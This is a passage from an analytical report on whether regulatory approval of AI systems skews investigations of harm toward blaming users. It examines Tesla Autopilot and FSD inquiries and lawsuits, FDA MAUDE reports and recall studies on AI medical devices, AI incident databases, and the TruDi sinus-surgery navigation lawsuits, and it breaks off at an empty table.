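On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update was an adequate remedy, because updated cars had continued to crash, owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse some of it. The agency later cited 20 crashes in updated cars. That number alone doesn't show that the update failed, because two million cars would have some crashes even with a good remedy. A fair test would compare the rate of crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the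 update.

So the agency found no defect in 2017 but had changed its mind by 2024, when it had far more crashes to study. If closing the first investigation did act as an approval, at most it delayed that change.

### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

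In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury gave the driver the larger share, as people tended to do in the experiments where a driver and a car both made mistakes. Because the jury could divide responsibility, McGee's obvious error did not rule out a finding against Tesla. A defect inquiry that ends in either a recall or a closure cannot assign a partial share like Tesla's 33%. The percentages are legal judgements about responsibility and don't measure how much each factor contributed physically.

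The NTSB warned in 2017 that nobody could analyse the data from such cars without the manufacturer's help. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find the crash data, but an expert working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Without this evidence, the jury would have known much more about the driver's mistake than about the car's behaviour.

### US inquiries in 2025 and 2026

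More recent inquiries concern FSD (Supervised), which handles city streets as well as highways. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million vehicles after reports that the system had run red lights and changed into oncoming lanes, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). It was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. A supervising driver could presumably have braked at some of those red lights, but NHTSA still treated the car's behaviour as a possible defect. A year earlier, it had opened an inquiry into four crashes in poor visibility.

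Sometimes the evidence favours the system. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports said that the car had been using driver assistance, and NHTSA added the crash to the nearly 50 special investigations of this kind that it had opened into Teslas since 2016 (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In July, federal investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). This is strong evidence that the software did not cause the acceleration, but it leaves open whether the car should have done more to counter a pedal error. Tesla had already introduced a safety feature for such errors by 2017.

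On 2 July, NHTSA also closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla had redacted the reasons.

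No one yet knows why the cars stopped, so the July closure should not yet be treated as evidence about these two crashes. The closed inquiry would be relevant if the cars braked for no reason. But Autopilot might have stopped them by design because the driver was unresponsive. It already did this in 2016, and Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, warned in a statement attached to the Williston report that stopping in a fast lane could cause serious collisions. If that is why the cars stopped, the problem would be the software's design rather than a malfunction.

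### The approved system in Europe

The closest approved counterpart is the European version of FSD (Supervised), which Tesla now sells as Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW approved it in April 2026. By December, drivers could use it in the Netherlands and eleven other EU countries, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026).

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own safety statistics. Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted criticised them. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). He said that RDW had relied on its own "independently verified testing" and not on Tesla's statistics (Stockopedia, *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*). RDW also denied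 that Tesla had misled it (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

If RDW's tests were sound and it gave the statistics no weight, leaving the approval in place was reasonable. Outsiders can't easily check either condition, because much of the file is confidential. Karremans also said that Teslas with the system had driven 24 million miles on Dutch roads "without any noteworthy incident", according to Stockopedia. Tesla had announced 23.6 million kilometres on 9 June, so "miles" is probably a mistake for kilometres. The distance may also have come from the company, as the mileage behind NHTSA's 40% figure did.

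RDW has continued to revise what it approved. In November it accepted Tesla's request to reduce the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). Anyone investigating a high-speed crash will need to know which setting the car had, since RDW approved both.

RDW says no relevant incidents have so far required it to intervene. NodoZone points out that the system may still have made mistakes that drivers corrected, and neither RDW nor Tesla has said how often drivers had to take over. The European Transport Safety Council has asked RDW how it monitors performance on real roads and whether the reporting rules in the UN regulation on driver assistance apply (ETSC, *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*). No investigation of a serious European crash has been published, so there is no finding to compare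 with the NTSB's on Williston, and no evidence yet on whether approval has shifted blame towards European drivers.

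## What databases of AI harm record about causes

Medicine has far more incident records than driving because American law requires companies to report harm and malfunctions involving their medical devices. The FDA publishes these reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database, which it uses mainly to spot possible hazards. Nearly all the AI devices in the database have clearance, but its information about causes is poor, so it is hard to tell from it whether approved systems escape blame.

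In March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for reports on all the products it regulates. The agency planned to replace MAUDE with this system in May, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to quickly replace adverse event reporters*. The launch did not change what companies must submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), so the weaknesses that researchers found in MAUDE's reports probably remain.

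### How a report enters MAUDE

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Manufacturers have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction, and five working days for some high-risk events. A malfunction that hurt nobody is still reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions.

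The manufacturer must also investigate the event and evaluate its cause, so the company that sold the device writes the first and often the only account of what went wrong.

Each report classifies the event as a death, injury or malfunction. A device-problem code, from an international list with 27 main categories, describes what seemed to go wrong, such as a software problem, an unexpected output or a problem with how somebody used the device. The manufacturer adds codes for its findings and conclusions, and a written narrative. Submitting a report is not an admission that the device caused the event.

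These entries can suggest different causes for the same event. Suppose a glucose meter gives a wrong reading, and its owner takes too much insulin and ends up in hospital. The event type is "injury", the problem code is for an incorrect reading, and the manufacturer may conclude that the owner used expired test strips. A researcher who counts problem codes will attribute this event to the device, while one who counts manufacturers' conclusions will attribute it to the owner.

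The codes also make AI errors hard to find. An AI system's misreading of a scan could be coded as an incorrect result or as a software problem. According to openFDA, the agency's public data service, the incorrect-result code appeared 161,618 times across all medical devices between May and September 2026, and the software-problem code appeared 9,388 times. Another 67,215 entries used a code for events with no identified device or use problem.

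### The 943 reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of these reports so far. It links 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 adverse event reports. Three product types accounted for almost three quarters of the reports.

| Product type | Malfunction | Injury | Death | Total |
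|---|---|---|---|---|
| System for identifying microbes | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Home blood glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| Analysis of blood flow in the heart | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| All others | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| All reports | 857 (91%) | 84 (9%) | 2 (0.2%) | 943 |

The researchers also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. This is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the four product types with the most reports account for only 82%. Even so, most of the reports concern a few products, so any overall percentage mostly describes those products.

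The "malfunction" category, which accounts for the 91%, covers reportable events in which nobody died or was seriously injured, and the user is blamed in many of the narratives. The figure therefore does not show that investigators found the device at fault in nine out of ten cases, which would be strong evidence against certification anchoring. For devices without AI, the malfunction share was 77%.

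Both death reports concerned DarioHealth's glucose monitor. In November 2018, a woman told the company that her husband, who used the monitor, had died, and later clarified that his death was unrelated to it. In February 2019, a man reported the death of his wife, who had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. Babic and colleagues consider "death" the wrong category for both reports, because that category is for deaths that a device caused or may have caused.

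They are probably right, but the reports don't prove that the monitor played no part. A relative may not know whether a wrong reading led to a wrong dose of insulin, and nobody independent appears to have checked. Neither two nor zero is therefore a reliable count of the deaths that these AI devices caused.

Basic facts were often missing too. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% had no date and 13% did not give an occupation. Without a date, an investigator may not be able to tell which version of the software was running.

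### How a fault can escape attribution

The simplest reason a device's role in harm goes unreported is that nobody suspects the device, which automation bias makes more likely. Users who distrust a device may also fail to report problems with it. Babic and colleagues imagine emergency doctors who find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it, so neither they nor the manufacturer files a report.

The product code for software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, one of the best-known uses of medical AI, had only two reports. Yet most radiologists in the survey described earlier thought their tool's false alerts were too frequent. Most such errors are evidently never reported to MAUDE, perhaps because a radiologist who dismisses a false alert prevents any harm.

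Some faults can be seen only across many cases. If a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may have been working correctly. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is overestimating the risk. An adverse event report describes one patient, so a hospital could have this problem for years without a reportable event.

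A fault can also go unrecorded when the manufacturer attributes the event to a person. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a system that analyses blood flow in the heart, and later developed serious chest pain. A CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. HeartFlow reported an injury, but after investigating, the company blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software.

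Babic and colleagues treat this as a case in which the event type made the device look worse than it was. But HeartFlow employs analysts to check and correct the software's output before the hospital receives a result. If one of these analysts made the mistake, it was part of the service the hospital bought. Clearing the software would then be like clearing MCAS because a pilot should have corrected it. An investigator would want to know what the software had shown the analyst and how often analysts make the same mistake.

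Other cases do seem to be the user's fault. One owner of a DarioHealth monitor admitted using expired test strips, and another said that the mistake was his own. The database still lists these reports as malfunctions. So user errors are sometimes coded as device problems, whereas certification anchoring would lead one to look for device problems coded as user errors.

Researchers can correct some wrong codes by reading the narratives, as *Adverse events associated with full-thickness resection devices in gastrointestinal endoscopy* did for a surgical device without AI. Recoding makes the records more consistent, but the narrative usually comes from the manufacturer too, so researchers may replace a careless code with one that serves the manufacturer's interests. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, also not about AI, points out that nobody independently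 verifies the causes in MAUDE. The same problem affects the reports on TruDi, a surgical navigation system with AI.

The manufacturer may also find no fault because it has too little information. One user refused to help DarioHealth troubleshoot, and the company concluded that it could not investigate. Another never answered the company's messages. "No fault found" is weak evidence that a device worked properly if nobody could examine the device or its logs.

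All of this could happen even if nobody trusted the FDA's clearance. A manufacturer has a financial reason to blame user error whether or not a regulator has reviewed its product, and hospital staff may be too busy to report a problem. MAUDE shows several places where certification anchoring could occur, but not whether it does.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of MAUDE reports on AI devices, found that user errors were particularly likely to cause harm, according to Babic and colleagues. The reporting rules could explain part of this result. A malfunction can be reportable even if nobody was hurt, but a user's mistake with a working device generally becomes reportable only if it contributes to a death or serious injury. The database would then leave out harmless user mistakes, which would make user error look more dangerous than it is.

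### Late and incomplete reports

Many reports arrive late. A 2025 study in *The BMJ*, led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University, examined about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of device from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers submitted 71% of them on time and 9.1% after more than 180 days, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. An investigator who searches for similar incidents soon after the first may find none because the other reports have not arrived.

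Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. The difference is therefore more likely due to a few companies being slow to report than to companies becoming complacent after passing the FDA's strictest review, which high-risk devices go through.

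A second *BMJ* study, published in November 2026, looked at summary reports, in which a manufacturer combines many events. Kenner (2026) described its results for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. The FDA had announced in 2019 that it was ending an earlier summary programme, but it continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it did not make public. Of the summary reports, 57% had the code for an event with no identified device or use problem, and 38% listed the device problem as "insufficient information". Another error made 11% of the reports look like single events, which hid nearly 12,000 other events.

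Companies used the older, larger programme to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*.

These figures cover all devices, and AI devices may be better or worse. They show that the number of reports depends heavily on the format a manufacturer is allowed to use. An investigator who found one summary report on a device might mistake a long series of failures for an isolated event.

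### What recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse event report, because the manufacturer has decided that it needs to correct or remove the product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for recalls of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices and found 182, affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

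Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices with 510(k) clearance. This figure can mislead because some devices had many recalls, and many others had been on sale so briefly that any recall had to be early. A better measure is the share of devices that avoided a recall, adjusted for how long each had been on the market. By this measure, the risk was still highest in the first year, when about 3.4% of devices had a recall, compared with another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that.

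That is a reason to give a new clearance less weight than one followed by years of widespread use. Someone investigating an incident six months after clearance would rely almost entirely on the original tests, and this is when manufacturers most often discover what those tests missed.

Manufacturers were also willing to name their own software as the cause. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) analysed the stated root causes of 162 recalls. Software design accounted for 68 (42%) and use error for only two. Manufacturers were still investigating another 37 (23%).

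Recalls show that clearance doesn't stop companies from finding fault with their products. But they are weak evidence of how companies explain incidents in general, because a company that blames the user usually has no reason to recall anything. Counting the causes of recalls therefore leaves out most cases in which a manufacturer wrongly concluded that its product was not at fault.

### Clinical evidence and the risk of recall

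If weakly tested devices have more recalls, an investigator should give their clearance less weight. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Their devices may also have more users, and so more people to notice a fault. The study had no usage figures to separate the two explanations.

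Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024, of which manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%). They recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those with no information about one. The team also looked for reports of problems in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries.

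Much of this difference may have other causes, such as the type of device. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate hazard ratios, which compare the recall rates of devices with and without a feature at any given time.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, compared with software alone | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe but no MAUDE report, compared with neither | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
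| Reported usage problem | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Report with insufficient information | 3.09 | 0.90 to 12.87 |
| No information about a clinical study, compared with having a study | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The last three intervals include 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers counted a feature as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, a much lower threshold than usual. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% with no information. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

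The two studies agree, and it would be surprising if testing made no difference. But they cover many of the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither gives an investigator a reliable figure for how much a clinical study reduces the risk of a fault.

Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). One explanation is that reports of misuse can be a sign of bad design, as with the repeated crashes by inattentive drivers using Autopilot. If users keep making the same mistake, the manufacturer may have to change the product.

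Timing complicates this explanation, because the model included whether anyone had reported a problem by August 2024 but not whether the report came before the recall. A recall may prompt users to report problems they would otherwise have ignored. The European notices are even harder to interpret, because manufacturers publish them to announce corrections, and some may describe the same correction as the American recall.

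Ren and colleagues also found no matching report or notice for 826 of the 903 devices. Of these, 22 had been recalled, which is about half of all the recalled devices. Some matches may have failed because names differed, but an investigator still shouldn't take an empty search as good evidence that a device has no known faults.

### What clearance had shown

An investigator also needs to know what kind of evidence supported a clearance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Of these, 12 had posted results, 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication, and only three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients,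 such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

Counting all 34 trials may slightly exaggerate the amount of prospective evidence, because the researchers' table classifies four of them as retrospective. But the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed any that the summaries did not mention. They found three trials in radiology, which has 1,059 of the devices.

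Most of the remaining devices had still undergone some testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the summaries of 368 of 691 devices (53%) reported some details of a study. Only six of these studies were randomised trials. Among the studies whose summaries gave the method of data collection, 83% used only existing data, for example by running the software on stored scans.

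Tests on stored scans are relevant to whether the software misread an image. If it correctly identified 95% of bleeds in a large and varied set of scans, an investigator knows roughly how often it misses one. But these tests provide much less evidence about what happens when a tired radiologist uses the software at the end of a shift. If a patient is harmed because a doctor accepted a wrong output, the investigator needs to know how doctors and the software perform together, and few clearances are based on evidence about that.

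Clearance doesn't require a trial with patient outcomes, and requiring one would be excessive for some low-risk tools. "The FDA cleared it" is therefore a poor answer to a claim that a device contributed to harm in use. The other 1,354 devices may still be safe, and the FDA may have been right to clear them.

### General databases of AI incidents

Outside medicine, the best-known collections rely mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects accounts of harm and near misses involving AI. Its basic record names the system's alleged developer, its alleged deployer and the people allegedly harmed. These fields don't record what caused the harm. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news stories from around the world and sort them into categories such as industry and type of harm.

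In 2022 Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor proposed adding information about causes to the AI Incident Database, using a classification that covers a system's goal, its technology and the technical failure behind the incident. News stories seldom contain enough detail to establish that failure, so the classification distinguishes between known and potential causes. Even a large collection of potential causes can't show whether investigators reached the right conclusion.

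The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks, uses a simpler scheme that classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The choice between human and AI fits a chatbot that gives dangerous advice better than it fits the Williston crash, to which two drivers and Autopilot's design all contributed. A researcher who had to choose one cause would lose the information most relevant to certification anchoring.

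News reports also tend to preserve early explanations. The first stories about the Katy crash, for example, pointed to the Tesla's driver assistance and not to the driver's use of the accelerator. The database record will keep the first explanation unless an editor updates it. In other cases, the first story blames the driver and the software fault emerges later, so records could overstate the role of either the software or the driver.

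The AI Incident Database's basic record has no standard field for prior approval, and the OECD monitor has no category for it. Researchers could look up each product's approval themselves, but they would need to know the product's version, the date of the incident and how people were using the product. For example, a story that mentions only "Tesla's self-driving software" gives too little information to determine whether any authority had approved the software.

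### Why usage figures matter

Even if these databases recorded whether each system was approved, they could not test the hypothesis without data on how much people used each system. Suppose an unapproved product has 100 incidents in 100,000 uses, and investigators correctly attribute half to the system and half to operators. For a similar approved product, they attribute only 17% of incidents to the system. The approved product could be failing less often, or investigators could be wrongly blaming operators for its failures.

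| Product | Uses | Attributed to system | Attributed to operator | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Approved, with fewer faults | 100,000 | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Approved, with the same faults but biased investigators | 100,000 | 17 | 83 | 17% |

In the second row, approval testing has removed 40 of the 50 faults, and investigators have identified the causes of the incidents correctly. In the third, the system still has all 50 faults, but investigators have blamed operators for 33 of them. A researcher with usage figures would notice that operator errors had apparently risen from 50 to 83 per 100,000 uses. Without those figures, the researcher would see that the system's share was 17% in both rows, and the larger number of incidents in the third might mean only that more people used the product.

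Even with usage figures, a rise in "operator error" would not prove bias in the investigations. Operators might actually make more mistakes with an approved product because they trust it too much, or hospitals might report approved products more often. The rise would still be a reason to re-examine the files.

MAUDE also offers almost no basis for comparing cleared devices with uncleared ones. The devices that need clearance have it, and those exempt from review are mostly simple and low-risk. Some hospital software needs no clearance because it falls outside the FDA's device rules, but for the same reason its makers don't have to file the adverse event reports that MAUDE collects.

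### A comparison that could test the hypothesis

Researchers would need to compare incidents involving similar systems, some approved and some not. They might compare the same product before and after approval, or in a country that requires approval and one that doesn't. Tesla's driver assistance is an obvious candidate, although the European and American versions differ. For each incident, they would need the software version, conditions of use, logs and original finding about the cause.

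Researchers could remove all mention of approval from the files and ask a panel of experts to judge the causes again. Suppose the panel names the system as a cause in 40 of 100 incidents with the approved product, where the original investigators named it in 20. For the unapproved product, the panel names it in 45 and the original investigators named it in 43. The original investigators would have disagreed with the panel far more often when the system was approved.

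Some of that gap could be justified, because the original investigators knew about the approval and the panel did not. The researchers should give the panel the relevant test results, such as the proportion of dangerous faults that the tests detect, without revealing that any authority had accepted them. If the gap remained, the investigators would probably have given weight to the approval itself, beyond the evidence behind it. Hiding the approval might be difficult, since experts would recognise some of the products.

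The panel could judge only incidents that somebody had reported. To estimate how many faults nobody noticed, the researchers would also have to check a random sample of the system's ordinary outputs. For a device that reads scans, they could compare its results with patients' later diagnoses, including those of patients whose doctors never suspected a mistake.

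## The TruDi surgical navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery. Its maker added machine learning in 2021, and adverse event reports then rose sharply. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The case involves both AI and FDA clearance, but no court or regulator has publicly determined what caused the strokes.

### Navigation and the machine-learning addition

Sinus surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, often without a direct view of the instrument's tip. TruDi shows the tip's position on a CT scan taken before the operation. A pad near the patient's head emits a magnetic field, a sensor in the tip detects it, and the system calculates where the tip is. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. At the start, the surgeon traces the patient's face with a probe so that the software can match the scan to the head, a step called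 registration. Acclarent's manual, *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022), states that the tip's position is accurate to within 2 mm.

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced the machine-learning software in 2021. Its two functions are TruSeg and TruPath, according to PR Newswire (2022). TruSeg identifies parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan, and TruPath draws the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The 2022 manual lists both under planning. The position of the instrument's tip still comes from magnetic tracking.

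Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. If the manual is complete, machine learning does not calculate that position. Machine learning could still contribute to an injury if TruSeg outlined the carotid artery in the wrong place and a surgeon steered a correctly tracked instrument into it. The update that added TruSeg could also have introduced an ordinary programming error into the tracking.

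### Which clearance applied

The FDA cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020 and version 3 in July 2023. Version 2 was therefore the latest cleared version when Acclarent added machine learning and when the two patients had their operations.

Innolitics, a medical software consultancy that republishes FDA files, found no mention of AI in the public summary for version 2. Engineers had compared the tip positions TruDi calculated with those from a highly accurate robot, and had run simulated operations and tests on cadavers. The FDA did not require clinical data. Its later recall record lists software 2.3.1 under the version 2 clearance, and the manual for software 2.3 already includes TruSeg. Acclarent therefore seems to have released the machine-learning functions without a new clearance. That can be lawful, because a manufacturer needs a new clearance only for a significant change, and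 it makes the first decision about whether a change is significant.

According to Innolitics, the version 3 summary lists manual editing of segmentations and a three-dimensional path display among the changes. The tests it describes again cover position, general software function and electrical safety. The summary gives no figure for how accurately the software identifies anatomy.

An investigator could reasonably treat the 2020 clearance as evidence that the magnetic tracking worked when the FDA reviewed it. The clearance provides almost no evidence about TruSeg, which came later.

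### The reports and the two lawsuits

The figures come from a Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA received seven malfunction reports and one injury report about TruDi in its first three years or so on the market, before the addition of AI, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These unconfirmed reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, including one patient who leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, another whose skull was punctured at the base by a surgeon, and two who had strokes after damage to a major artery.

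The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had balloon sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Marc Dean performed both operations in Texas. Ralph's was on 23 June 2022 and Fernihough's was on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database entries *Erin Ralph* and *Donna Fernihough*. Both entries describe TruDi's role as alleged and include the companies' denials.

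Ralph first tried to find out whom to sue. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), a Texas appeals court judgment, lists the three explanations Ralph was considering: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the device, particularly its AI. She already had an affidavit from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company, but her lawyer called this evidence inconclusive. Dean's records reportedly showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and the monitoring had seemed to work properly.

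A trial court ordered Acclarent to testify and hand over documents before any lawsuit. The appeals court reversed the order on 7 June 2024, two weeks before Ralph's deadline to sue, because she had not shown why she needed the evidence so early. Yeary (2024), a commentator sympathetic to manufacturers, agreed that patients should have to file a lawsuit before they can obtain such evidence. There is a good reason for this rule, since without it people could demand a company's internal documents on mere suspicion. But the reversal meant that Ralph had to decide whether to accuse the manufacturer while most of her evidence concerned the people in the operating room.

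Ralph then sued Acclarent and others in Dallas County, alleging that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court. She alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, ignored a warning from Dean about unresolved problems, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret.

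The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. It would be alarming if the software mislabelled one structure in five. If the figure measures how closely the software's outlines overlap with an expert's, it could be fairly ordinary, because experts' outlines also differ from each other.

Both lawsuits were still in progress in February 2026. By early December, there were no news reports of a trial, settlement or decisive ruling in either.

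### How the parties explain the injuries

Both patients attribute their strokes at least partly to TruDi's AI. Dean has not commented publicly, and his lawyer cited patient privacy and the litigation as reasons. Dean's interests conflict, because a fault in TruDi would help to explain his patients' injuries, but Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

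Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. The clearance file partly supports this by naming Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the physical manufacturer (Innolitics). Acclarent's role bears on which company is liable, not on whether the device misled the surgeon.

Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. It also says that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the injuries occurred. Integra is right that such reports do not establish cause, but it understates their content, since most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong location.

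None of these companies publicly blames the surgeon. Medtronic, by contrast, told the FDA that "user confusion" explained some reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms.

Reuters reported no finding from the FDA about what caused the TruDi injuries, but the agency did record the cause of a related fault. In September 2023, Acclarent began a recall because software version 2.3.1 displayed the tip of one instrument, a curette, in the wrong place. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), this could lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The agency gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had version 2.3.2.

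The recall covered only the curette, and both stroke patients had balloon procedures, so it does not explain their strokes. But it does show that TruDi's software could show an instrument in the wrong place, as the injury reports allege, possibly with no contribution from machine learning. Evidence that the AI did not cause the injuries would therefore not rule out a fault elsewhere in the system.

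### Why the rise in reports is weak evidence

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly tenfold increase in the yearly number. If surgeons also performed ten times as many operations with it each year, the number of reports per operation would not have changed.

Use grew. Surgeons completed the first cases in April 2018 at two facilities, according to Johnson & Johnson (2018), and the 2023 recall covered 141 systems in 29 states and Washington, DC. However, neither figure is a count of operations, and many of the recalled systems may already have been in use before the addition.

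The operations may also have become riskier. Version 1 was for procedures in the nose and sinuses, and the 2020 clearance extended TruDi to surgery at the base of the skull. If surgeons took up this new use gradually, leaks of cerebrospinal fluid could have become more common after 2021 even if the software made no errors. Version 2 also had a new magnetic emitter. In simulated operations its average error was 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for version 1. The "before" period therefore includes two versions that differed in more than software.

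Reuters divided the reports by date, but a report from 2022 could concern a machine that still had older software. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Information for Use* (2018) covers software version 1.4, and its *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020) covers version 2.1.1. There were at least three more releases by the end of 2023. Unless a report gives the software version, a researcher cannot tell whether the machine had TruSeg.

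Attention can increase reporting too. In its recall notice, Acclarent asked hospitals to report any problems with the curette. Law firms now look for clients through material such as Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, although publicity after November 2025 cannot explain injuries reported by then. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event, so 100 reports could represent fewer than 100 events.

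The share of reports that involved an injury fell only slightly, from one in eight to about one in ten. Wider use of an equally safe system would produce this pattern, but so would a system that failed more often in the same ways.

The rise is still a good reason to investigate, because a tenfold increase after a software change is what one would expect if the change had introduced a serious fault. The companies presumably have sales figures that could show whether greater use explains the increase.

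### Evidence that could identify the cause

Navigation errors were a known problem before TruDi had any AI. In 2017 the FDA advised surgeons to check navigation systems repeatedly during an operation by touching a recognisable landmark with the instrument and comparing the instrument's real position with the one displayed, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017). Acclarent also tells surgeons to verify positions throughout the operation. These instructions are a reason to ask whether Dean made such checks, but a missed check would not explain any error in the display.

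The possible causes would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
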